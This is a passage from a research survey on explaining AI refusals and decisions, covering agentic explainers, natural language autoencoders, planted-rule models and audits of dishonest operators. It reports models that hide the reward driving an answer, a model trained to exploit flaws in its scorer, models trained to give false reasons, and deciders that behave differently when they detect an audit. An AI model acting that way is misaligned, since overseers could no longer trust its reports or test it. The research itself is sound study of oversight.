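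Some of the recent evidence is positive. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to separate self-knowledge from what an outside observer could infer, and reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own behavior. But their performance doesn't transfer easily from one task to another, which may be why other researchers keep getting different answers.

Karvonen and colleagues also had two Qwen models explain their own unexpected responses. These explanations didn't help predictors at all, although explanations had helped with medical and employment records. The researchers think the difference in tasks may be the reason, since a patient's record has a handful of labelled features and a conversation can contain almost anything. A loan application is more like the patient's record, but a command blocked midway through a long coding session is more like the conversation.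 People are also most likely to want a reason when a refusal surprises them.

### An outside explainer that can run the decider

The outside models discussed so far could only read. An explainer that can also run the decider on altered requests doesn't have to rely on the decider's self-reports. Karvonen and colleagues built one to collect their examples. Their explainer is an AI agent that picks out an unexpected response, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, runs the target model repeatedly on each version, and writes an explanation based on the results.

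In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function would return. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Removing the rest of the program hardly changed the error rate. The agent could therefore attribute the error to the names with some confidence, although Gemma had never mentioned them as a cause.

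An investigation costs about $1 to $2, plus the cost of running the target. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured results of the edits more than the explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this kind of checking makes explanations more faithful. XAI is short for explainable AI. The paper's system, FAX, has a language model draft an explanation using standard tools such as SHAP, then splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by running the decider on altered inputs. For example, if the draft claims that a game-playing network made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron from the game and see whether the network still makes the pickaxe. If it does, FAX drops or rewrites the claim. If the test is inconclusive, FAX leaves the claim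 out or marks it as uncertain.

In the main benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, three small neural networks make the decisions in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. The networks choose actions but can't write, so they can't explain themselves. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a game state and a question such as why the network is collecting wood.

The researchers score an explanation by having a language model derive five predictions from it about what the network would do if the state were different. They then run the network and count how many predictions are correct.

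| Explainer | Share of predictions that came true |
|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 |
| Language model with free use of tools | 0.18 |
| FAX without the checking stage | 0.17 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of checking | 0.18 |
| Tool outputs with no language model | 0.20 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

The fourth row rules out revision alone as the reason FAX did better. Kim and colleagues had the model start from the same drafts and reflect on what to keep, change or remove, without running the decider. This didn't measurably change the drafts' score, and FAX beat the reflecting version in 34 of 41 scenarios. Readers couldn't have spotted the difference from the writing, since FAX scored 0.97 for fluency and its unchecked version scored 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1.

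The scoring may favor FAX, however. An explanation that includes the result of a test gives the scoring model a prediction that is bound to come true. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of simple, directly tested behavior may get easier tests. In a separate experiment on tables of personal data, they gave predictions copied from the explanation less than a third of the usual weight, but they don't describe a similar discount for the game. FAX did no better than its unchecked version in the table experiment (0.70 and 0.71). The size of its lead in the game also depended on the scoring model. With a smaller one, FAX scored 0.28 and the next best explainer scored 0.17.

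The comparison also didn't include an unchecked explainer that could use the same number of extra runs of the decider however it liked. FAX's advantage might therefore come partly from having more information and only partly from testing specific claims. Either would be a reason to let an explainer query the decider.

### Knowing the decider or knowing the subject

An explainer can also do well by knowing the subject, even if it knows nothing about the decider. In the experiment on personal data, Kim and colleagues used classifiers that predicted diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, where random guessing would score about 0.5, and no other explainer, including FAX, did better. Anyone who has read about diabetes can guess that a classifier will use blood sugar, and will usually be right.

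To show this, the researchers removed the most important feature from each classifier's data (blood sugar, number of prior crimes and loan amount) and retrained the classifiers. The language model without access had no information about the change, and its average score fell. FAX could run the new classifiers, and its score stayed almost the same, at 0.71. The effect varied between datasets, and retraining also changed the classifiers in other ways, so Kim and colleagues treat the result as a warning about such benchmarks rather than a precise measurement.

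They deal with the problem by giving the three networks in their game different goals. One got extra rewards for progress towards diamonds, another for collecting items, and the third lost points for attacking monsters. Two networks can take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so a general account of how to play the game won't explain both.

Knowledge of the subject may also be why other families' explanations did so well in the swapping test. Two models that have learned that high blood sugar indicates diabetes will give similar reasons, and each will largely explain the other correctly.

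An outside model could explain many credit denials correctly by always citing debt or late payments, because most lenders care about both. It would be much less likely to guess that a lender had considered the default rate among former students of the applicant's college, the kind of factor that Massachusetts accused Earnest of leaving off its menu of reasons for denial. Its guesses are least reliable when a decision depends on something unusual, which is also when the applicant most needs the true reason.

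### Choosing an explainer for refusals

Privileged access doesn't matter when the system that decides to refuse can't write. A fixed rule provides no explanation beyond its log, and a classifier such as Na's LeanGuard outputs only labels. A second model then has to write the reason, and the benchmark results suggest letting that model run the system that made the decision.

For a decider that can write, such as the Codex reviewer, the evidence slightly favors using its own explanation or one from a copy trained to explain. But the advantage is small where researchers measured it on explanations, and some of the prediction studies found none. In the swapping test, both explainers had seen the same case. Claude Code's main agent, however, can see tool results that its classifier never receives, and it could cite them in explaining a refusal however well the classifier can explain itself. Giving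 the explainer exactly what the decider received may therefore matter more than which model writes the explanation.

Checking claims one at a time also has a weakness that matters particularly for refusals. For example, public housing rules barred the family both for its assets and for owning a home. If FAX lowered the assets and ran the rules again, the family would still be refused, so FAX would treat the claim about assets as refuted, and likewise the claim about the home. Unless it also tried changing both together, it could delete the only two true reasons.

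Checking also costs money. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without the checking stage. That could be too expensive for explaining every decision, but refusals can be rare. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewer denied seven. Investigating all seven with Karvonen and colleagues' method would cost roughly $7 to $14, plus running the reviewer. Each edited request would need several runs, so this method would suit a later audit better than a reply to a waiting agent.

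A company could also adapt the retraining experiment to test its own explainer. It could change the upload gate to block files containing tokens, regardless of destination, then resubmit the same log file to the same unlisted site. The gate would still block the upload, but now because of the token. If the explainer gave the same reason before and after the change, it would be describing what such gates usually do, and would be right about one version of the gate only by luck.

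## Explainers that read the decider's internal activations

An explainer that runs the decider on altered requests can test only the alterations someone thought to try. If a guard model blocked an upload because of the language of the comments in the file, tests that changed only the destination and the access token would miss it. Reading the decider's internal activations might suggest that cause, because anything that influenced the verdict also affected the activations.

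### Turning an activation into words

A language model represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's list, partly using the lists for earlier tokens, and the model computes its next token from the last layer's output. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation partway through the stack may reflect the topic of the text, its tone and what the model is likely to write next. This information is spread over many numbers, so nobody can read it directly.

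A probe, like the one Na used on a guard model, checks an activation for a single property that a researcher chose in advance. Researchers can instead have a second language model describe the activation in ordinary words. They insert the activation into that model where a token would normally go and ask what the activation means. The second model usually needs training to answer well, and most training methods require activations whose contents the researchers already know. They rarely have such examples for the reasons behind the first model's decisions.

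Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train the describer without known answers. Their system, a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

1. One model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. It doesn't receive the text that produced the activation.
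2. The other model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. A program measures the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.
4. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild activations more accurately from them.

Let h be the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

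FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and always guessing the average activation gives 0. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be "thinking" at the end of each. They trained both halves of the NLA on these guesses, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of those guesses.

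### What the descriptions revealed

The most useful descriptions pointed to causes the researchers hadn't suspected. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote anything in it, as if the model had inferred that the user was a native speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

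Another experiment came closer to testing a reason for a decision. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change of the same kind had less effect.

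This is a counterfactual test inside the model, and it supports the claim that the reward influenced the answer. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API. The same method changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" only about half the time.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which reports experiments on a smaller model, also gives accuracy figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA. The NLA's claims about a text's theme were accurate 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about names or other specific entities and 24% for claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for recurring themes, and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighboring tokens.

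Those percentages cover only claims that someone can check against the text. A refusal notice would contain claims about why the model did something, and there is no reference answer to check those against.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully rebuilding an activation from its description cannot establish a claim of that kind. They divide a description into an identifying part, which picks out the activation, and a characterizing part, which gives its role in producing the output. One of their examples describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating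 the reader's social class, might barely change the score.

For example, suppose a neural guard model replaces the rule at the upload gate, and it has learned to block uploads to unlisted sites and ignore access tokens. Its activation just before the verdict may still reflect the token, because the token is in the file it has just read. A verbalizer could write, "An upload of a log with a credential to an outside site, which the model is blocking to protect the credential." Most of that sentence helps the reconstructor. The last clause is false, but training would not necessarily remove it.

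The experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* show how false an explanation can be while still allowing the activations to be rebuilt from it. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Starting guesses | FVE after training | Accurate claims before main training | Accurate claims after |
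|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were inaccurate. The ordinary NLA became less accurate as it got better at rebuilding them. Part of the explanation is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the paragraph about that word matters most for rebuilding. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and its NLAs were much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, but it is still strong evidence against treating a high FVE as proof that a description is true.

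Better training can reduce the false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbalizer to convey the whole range of activations that would fit its description, rather than a single activation, and reported that this curbed the growth of invented claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used another model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it for a short phase at the end improved accuracy without much loss elsewhere.

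Neither remedy necessarily makes the characterizing part true. The judge that Bazzani and Mossing used ignored claims about the model's inner state because it had no way to check them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), another attempt to make descriptions verifiable, explicitly limits faithfulness to whether each claim is true of the activation and excludes what the model then does with it.

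### A check that could refute the explanation

Šekrst and Geld want every claim about an internal state's role to be tested in a way that it could fail. Their example is an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature for Texas that seemed to lead to the answer, Austin. When they suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

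A simpler test, by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned. An explainer that receives only the request and the verdict automatically fails this test. If someone scrambled the guard's weights and the guard still happened to block the upload, the explainer would receive the same input and could still cite the token.

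An NLA would probably pass, since scrambled weights would produce activations unlike any it had learned to describe. But it could also pass if its descriptions reflected only the topic of the request. The test detects explainers that ignore the decider, but it can miss an explainer that reads the decider's activations and misdescribes them.

For NLAs, Šekrst and Geld propose editing the characterizing clause and running both versions of the description through the reconstructor, as in the reward experiment. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score never supported the clause, and users should treat it as unverified. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the behavior changes as the clause implies. Šekrst and Geld also propose putting the characterizing clause in a separate field from the rest of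 the description. A developer would then see "upload, outside site, credential" in one field and "blocked to protect the credential (untested)" in the other.

They doubt that such checks are available where people most want them, for instance when deciding whether a model secretly believes it is being tested, because nobody can observe that belief. Refusals are easier to check, because the verdict is visible and the company can run the guard again on a changed request.

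### Whose knowledge the description contains

A describer is a language model, so it may report what it already knows instead of what the decider's activation contains. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with two methods that preceded NLAs. They first used questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained to read activations answered 64% correctly on average. An ordinary Llama model given the text but no activations also scored 64%, so good results on these questions don't show that the describer learned anything from the activations.

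They then invented people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies, and trained the target model on their biographies. The describers had not been trained on these facts, so they could get them only from the target's activations. Both methods scored zero on every question. In the reverse experiment, the describer was trained on the biographies and the target was not. A faithful describer would have found nothing to report, but these gave the answers from the biographies between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and question. Likewise, a describer trained on many texts about leaked passwords could report concern about the token in a guard that ignores tokens.

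There is better evidence that NLAs can convey something beyond the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. It did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text with almost every wording of the question. The descriptions evidently brought out information that the model had but couldn't report when asked. However, another model could infer this information from the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

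Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave an NLA to an AI agent that was investigating a model with a hidden goal. In an earlier study, Marks and colleagues had trained that model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the NLA, agents could find this goal without access to the training data, which they could not do reliably with tools based on a fixed list of internal features. But the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so it may already have contained information about the flaws. Finding the hidden goal doesn't require knowing which of the two models the information came from, but explaining what influenced a particular verdict does.

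### Presence and influence

To explain a refusal, a describer has to show which facts changed the verdict, not just which ones the decider noticed. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the NLA's descriptions do this. They gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. The square had influenced Qwen if it chose the marked answer but got the question right without the square, and had not if it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the square had influenced Qwen.

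Scores on this test rose early in training and then levelled off. The changes that helped NLAs on most other tests, such as reading several layers at once, made no clear difference here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

Karvonen and colleagues found much the same with varied prompts. They gave predictors the output of three kinds of activation tool, including NLAs, and asked whether a particular edit would change a model's behavior. The predictors did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing how they used them. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned the feature in the prompt and the behavior. But for edits that did change the behavior, only 0.6% of cases included an explicit statement that the feature caused the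 behavior.

### Models with planted rules

These studies can't measure how close an explanation comes to the full basis for a decision, because nobody knows the full basis for an ordinary language model's decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by training models to follow known rules. They made 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and trained each to answer yes or no according to a randomly generated rule that used one to four of the ten facts in the input. They kept only versions that followed their rule at least 95% of the time.

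In one of three scenarios, the model receives ten facts about a request to an AI system and answers whether there is a policy violation, much as a guard model would. The table shows the paper's example, in which the answer is yes.

| Fact | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight level | Low | In the true rule |
| Logging | Off | In the true rule |
| Estimated risk | 90 out of 100 | In the true rule |
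| User authorization | Unauthorized | Decoy |
| User trust score | 22 out of 100 | Decoy |
| Request complexity | 85 out of 100 | Decoy |
| Deployment phase | Deployment | Neither |
| Tool access | Enabled | Neither |
| Turns in the conversation | 12 | Neither |
| Minutes since the last request | 5 | Neither |

Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to answer and then give a faithful reason. In this example, that reason would be that oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was above 70. They trained another third to give an unfaithful reason after the answer, based on a separate rule that used none of the same facts. Here, it would be that the user was unauthorized and untrusted and the request was complex. They trained the rest only to answer. The unfaithful reason in this example is at least as plausible as the faithful one, since most people would expect a policy to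 depend on whether the user is authorized.

The researchers then tested what helps an outsider work out the rule. GPT-5.1 received ten requests with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. GPT-4.1 applied that guess to the other 90 requests. The tools fell into several groups:

- Eliciting a reason means starting the model's reply with its own answer and "because", and letting it continue.
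- Gradient methods calculate how much the model's preference for yes over no would shift if a part of the input changed very slightly. Relevance patching is a refined version.
- The logit lens converts activations at each layer into the words they would predict if the model stopped there. A related method finds the words most similar to an activation.
- Sparse autoencoders break activations into thousands of features with short labels, and circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another.

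The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three scenarios. The margins of error are about two points either way.

| Information added to the ten examples | Models with no trained reason | Models with faithful reasons | Models with unfaithful reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's elicited reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
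| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similar words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model gave true reasons, asking for them worked better than any other method, but when it gave false ones, asking worked slightly worse than using the examples alone. Relevance patching helped in all three conditions because it doesn't rely on the model's stated reasons. The other tools for examining the model's internals gave no reliable improvement. For the policy scenario, Zhong and colleagues published separate figures only for models without trained reasons. Relevance patching scored 81.4% on those models, compared with 76.8% for the examples alone.

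The false reasons did more harm when the task was to identify the right facts. Zhong and colleagues scored each guessed rule out of 100 on whether it named all the relevant facts and no others. For the models with unfaithful reasons, guesses from the examples alone scored 64.2, adding the elicited reason lowered this to 56.2, and adding relevance patching raised it to 75.6. A refused user would care more about this score than about predictions for 90 other requests.

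No tool did well on the hardest rules. With four relevant facts and no trained reasons, every method based on a language model predicted 57% to 61% of answers correctly, not far above chance. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the process, and its best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that no tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by more than √(I/2), where I is the information the tool's output adds about the new answer once the examples, the stated reason and the new request are known. If a faithful reason already spells out the whole rule, I is zero and looking inside the model can't help. In practice, though, it is hard to know whether the reason is faithful.

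To find out why gradients worked, the researchers examined the importance scores that tools gave to five of the facts in a scenario about buying cars. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in its score with relevance patching, but about 2% with the logit lens, where 47% depended on which fact it was. Most of the tools showed that the model had registered the car's brand or color, whether or not the model used them to decide. The gradient methods differed because they measured how the answer would respond to a change.

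Pando did not include NLAs, and its rules are much tidier than a real guard's. But it uses a small model and ten clearly labelled facts, so tools that fail there are unlikely to do better on a long coding session.

### What a refusal explainer would gain

Activations would help most with guards that output only a label, such as Na's LeanGuard. A description of such a guard's activations could suggest facts to investigate that an auditor wouldn't think of from the request alone, as happened with the Russian answers. For guards that do write a reason, a description could also alert an auditor to something the activations reflect but the reason leaves out.

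The computation required limits how often a company could do this. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging activations over a stretch of text. Averaging worked for information present throughout the stretch but diluted anything present at only one point. For a refusal, reading a few activations just before the verdict might be enough, if the reason is still detectable there.

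A description would still only list possible causes of the verdict. Suppose it mentions a credential, an outside site and comments in Russian. A tester could run the guard on all eight combinations of those three facts, several times each, and include in the notice only the facts that change the verdict. When there are too many combinations to test, gradients could suggest which facts to try first, though they measure the effect of tiny changes and might underrate a fact when another is enough to cause a block by itself.

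Even Pando used a counterfactual test to determine which facts each model relied on. It replaced each fact with random values 10,000 times while keeping the other nine fixed, and counted the fact as relevant if the model's answer changed more than 1% of the time.

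## Whether an outsider can catch a false reason

Most of the false reasons described so far were honest mistakes, but an operator may prefer a false reason to the true one. A lender that rejected applicants because of their age would admit to illegal discrimination by telling them so. The lender can run any test it likes on its own model, while the applicant, and often the auditor, sees only the verdicts and the stated reasons.

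*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model all want the true explanation, but a bank whose customer may contest a refusal has an interest in giving an explanation that is hard to challenge.

### Why one refusal can't expose a lie

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an operator that gives a false reason for a refusal to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin color but gives another reason, such as their white shoes. The person at the door can confirm that their shoes are white and that they didn't get in, but not that the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

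Le Merrer and Trédan prove that an operator can always find a rule that fits a single refusal and uses only facts the operator is willing to admit to considering. The crudest such rule, which refuses this exact person and accepts everyone else, would convince nobody, but many other rules also fit. Exactly half of all possible rules do, because every rule that refuses the person has an opposite that reverses all its verdicts and so accepts that person.

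Suppose the operator of the upload gate will admit only to checking for access tokens. The gate could then follow one of four rules: block everything, block nothing, block files with tokens, or block files without them. "Block everything" and "block files with tokens" both fit the blocked log file, and the developer would find the token rule quite believable.

### How two answers can contradict each other

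Suppose two people apply to a lender that secretly refuses everyone aged 60 or over and approves anyone younger who has spent at least two years in their job.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 62 | 49 |
| Income | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Years in current job | 3 | 3 |
| Verdict | Refused | Approved |
| Stated reason | We refuse anyone who earns less than €35,000 | We approve anyone with two years in their job |

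Each reason is believable by itself, but if the lender refused everyone who earned less than €35,000, it would have refused Ben. Le Merrer and Trédan call such a case an *incoherent pair*: two applicants who match on every fact the operator admits to using but get different verdicts. No rule based on those facts alone could produce both verdicts. Their proof shows that every decider that relies on hidden facts has at least one such pair, and that an honest decider has none.

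Ana and Ben would have to find each other, and their incomes would have to match. If Ben earned €40,000, the lender could tell them both that it requires €35,000, and nothing would look wrong. Even the contradiction in the table doesn't prove that age was the cause. The lender might have considered another difference between them, or retrained its model between the two applications.

The stated reasons contradict each other only because they are rules that apply to everyone. A US credit notice that lists "income" doesn't imply that the lender refuses everybody with that income, because other factors can make up for it. An allowed deployment wouldn't contradict Claude Code's label [Production Deploy] either, since the user may have authorized it. An operator can therefore avoid contradicting itself by keeping its reasons vague. Ana and Ben's different verdicts would still be suspicious, but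 only to someone who knew every fact the lender used. Le Merrer and Trédan mention a study of Facebook's advertising that observed up to 893 features per user.

### How many pairs an auditor needs

To estimate how hard contradictions are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which covers 1,000 bank customers. They assumed the operator would hide four facts about each customer. They took 50 customers who were not in the training data, replaced each one's hidden facts with those of each of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the verdict changed.

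If a share p of pairs exposes a contradiction, the chance that none of n random pairs exposes one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column gives the smallest n for which this chance is below 1%.

| Hidden facts changed | Verdicts that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 |
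| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

Le Merrer and Trédan report higher counts, from 160 to 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance rather than the 99% they mention. Either way, a regulator who can query the model could do this in an afternoon, but a single applicant could not. The operator can also limit how many queries one person sends.

Severe discrimination is much easier to catch than slight discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 50% of one group and 20% of another, and never approves someone from the second group while refusing an otherwise identical person from the first. Then the lender treats the two applicants differently in 30% of matched pairs, and an auditor who tests 13 pairs has a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If the rates are 50% and 49%, the auditor needs 459 pairs for the same chance.

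Those counts assume that the auditor can choose whom to compare. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a group of applicants who can only pool the verdicts and explanations they happened to receive. It treats each explanation as a simple rule that applies to people similar to the applicant, and proves that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population the rule covers. If each rule covers one person in a million, the group needs on the order of a million cases.

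Rules for complex models can be narrower still. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which a reasonably accurate linear explanation of a model with d variables covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. For 20 variables, that is less than one person in a billion, so almost nobody could contradict the explanation. They conclude that users can't verify explanations of such models by pooling them, and that an auditor needs access to the model. Their proof doesn't cover methods based on Shapley values, which many credit tools use, because those methods don't specify which other people an explanation applies to.

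### Substitute models that look fair

An operator can also mislead people about the whole model by publishing a simple one that supposedly summarizes it. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) built a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules to stand in for a complex model. The rules must treat two groups more equally than the complex model does, while agreeing with it as often as possible. They tried this on a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 and one that predicts who will reoffend. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' rates of receiving the same prediction.

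| Model | Groups | Gap in the real model | Gap in the substitute | Predictions on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men and women | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | Black and white people | 17 points | 8 points | 74.8% |

A tool that ranks factors by influence put sex second in the actual income model and last in the substitute. An auditor who examined only the substitute would conclude that sex hardly mattered.

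Explaining one complaint at a time was even easier. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose closest matches in the data showed a gap between men and women. With the strongest emphasis on fairness, the program found, for each woman, a rule list that also rejected her but showed no gap among those matches.

The substitutes do leave evidence. Someone with enough real verdicts would notice that the substitute for reoffending gives the wrong verdict for a quarter of people. But an honest summary of a complex model also makes mistakes, so an auditor would have to show that these mistakes were suspicious. One proposed test checks whether a substitute is less accurate for some groups than for others. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that any imperfect summary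 will show some difference between groups. Aïvodji and colleagues also found that their rule lists fitted new people slightly less well than the people the lists were tailored to, so an operator might get caught when more people complain.

### Deciders that recognize a test

An auditor who can query the real decider doesn't have to rely on a substitute, but can still be misled. Explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP query the decider with altered applications, many of which don't resemble any real person's. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a decider can be built to use race or sex alone on real people's applications and a harmless rule on anything that looks like a tool's query.

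LIME then ranked a harmless factor first for every person tested in two datasets about crime, and for 91% in a credit dataset. The disguise was less effective against SHAP. When the harmless rule used one factor, race or sex was no longer ranked first in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. When it used two, the figures were 67% and 71% on the crime datasets. The deciders disguised against SHAP also gave 9% to 25% of real people a different verdict than the undisguised decider would have. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense against this kind of manipulation.

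If the operator is dishonest, the result weakens the case for letting an explainer run the decider, as FAX does. Comparing real applicants avoids the problem but finds fewer contradictions. When Le Merrer and Trédan gave one hidden fact a random value, 8.09% of the resulting profiles exposed a contradiction, more than with realistic values. However, an operator might well recognize such profiles as artificial.

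Operators can also recognize the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, then ran the same searches itself and deleted the ads it found.

An operator that knows which queries belong to an audit needs to falsify very few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, changing two answers can hide one percentage point of disparity. If the auditor already knew the right answers to 20 of the 400, the chance of catching either change would be only about 10% (1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰). They propose making the operator answer a much larger set of queries, while encryption hides which answers the auditor reads. The operator then has to falsify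 far more answers to be confident of passing. The scheme assumes an honest auditor, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who secretly works with the operator.

### True reasons chosen to mislead

A dishonest lender may not need to lie to hide its real reason. Hinns and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman it would have approved her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. That is true, but the lender would also have approved her if she had been a man. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different explanations of this kind for each person in the German Credit data, so a lender has many to choose from.

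Hinns and colleagues tested whether even an auditor with the operator's code could catch this selection. Their operator claimed to report whichever explanation changed the fewest facts, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor could find nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but in 8 of the first 100 it could find another explanation that changed fewer facts. Many explanations tie because they change the same number of facts, and the operator could choose among them without breaking its stated rule. When the operator instead claimed to minimize the overall size of the changes, ties were less of a problem and the auditor could catch it within the first 10 cases.

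An operator that chooses its standard for judging explanations after seeing them can usually find a respectable standard that favors the explanation it wants. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust fixing the procedure in advance, including its random settings, more than trying to detect selection afterwards.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can query the decider should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. That is good advice for finding discrimination, but testing the decisions doesn't establish whether the stated reasons are true. A lender could treat every group equally and still send notices that name the wrong factors, and applicants would waste time fixing those factors.

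They also argue that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision. Even if that's true, an auditor can still reject a reason that cites a fact the model never received.

### What access and cryptographic proofs add

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each of the three resources helps an auditor. When the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and more computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. Access to the internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or swapped in its answer to a different one. A regulator may therefore be able to measure discrimination from outside if the developer reports the model's real answers, but need access to the internals to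 check that it does.

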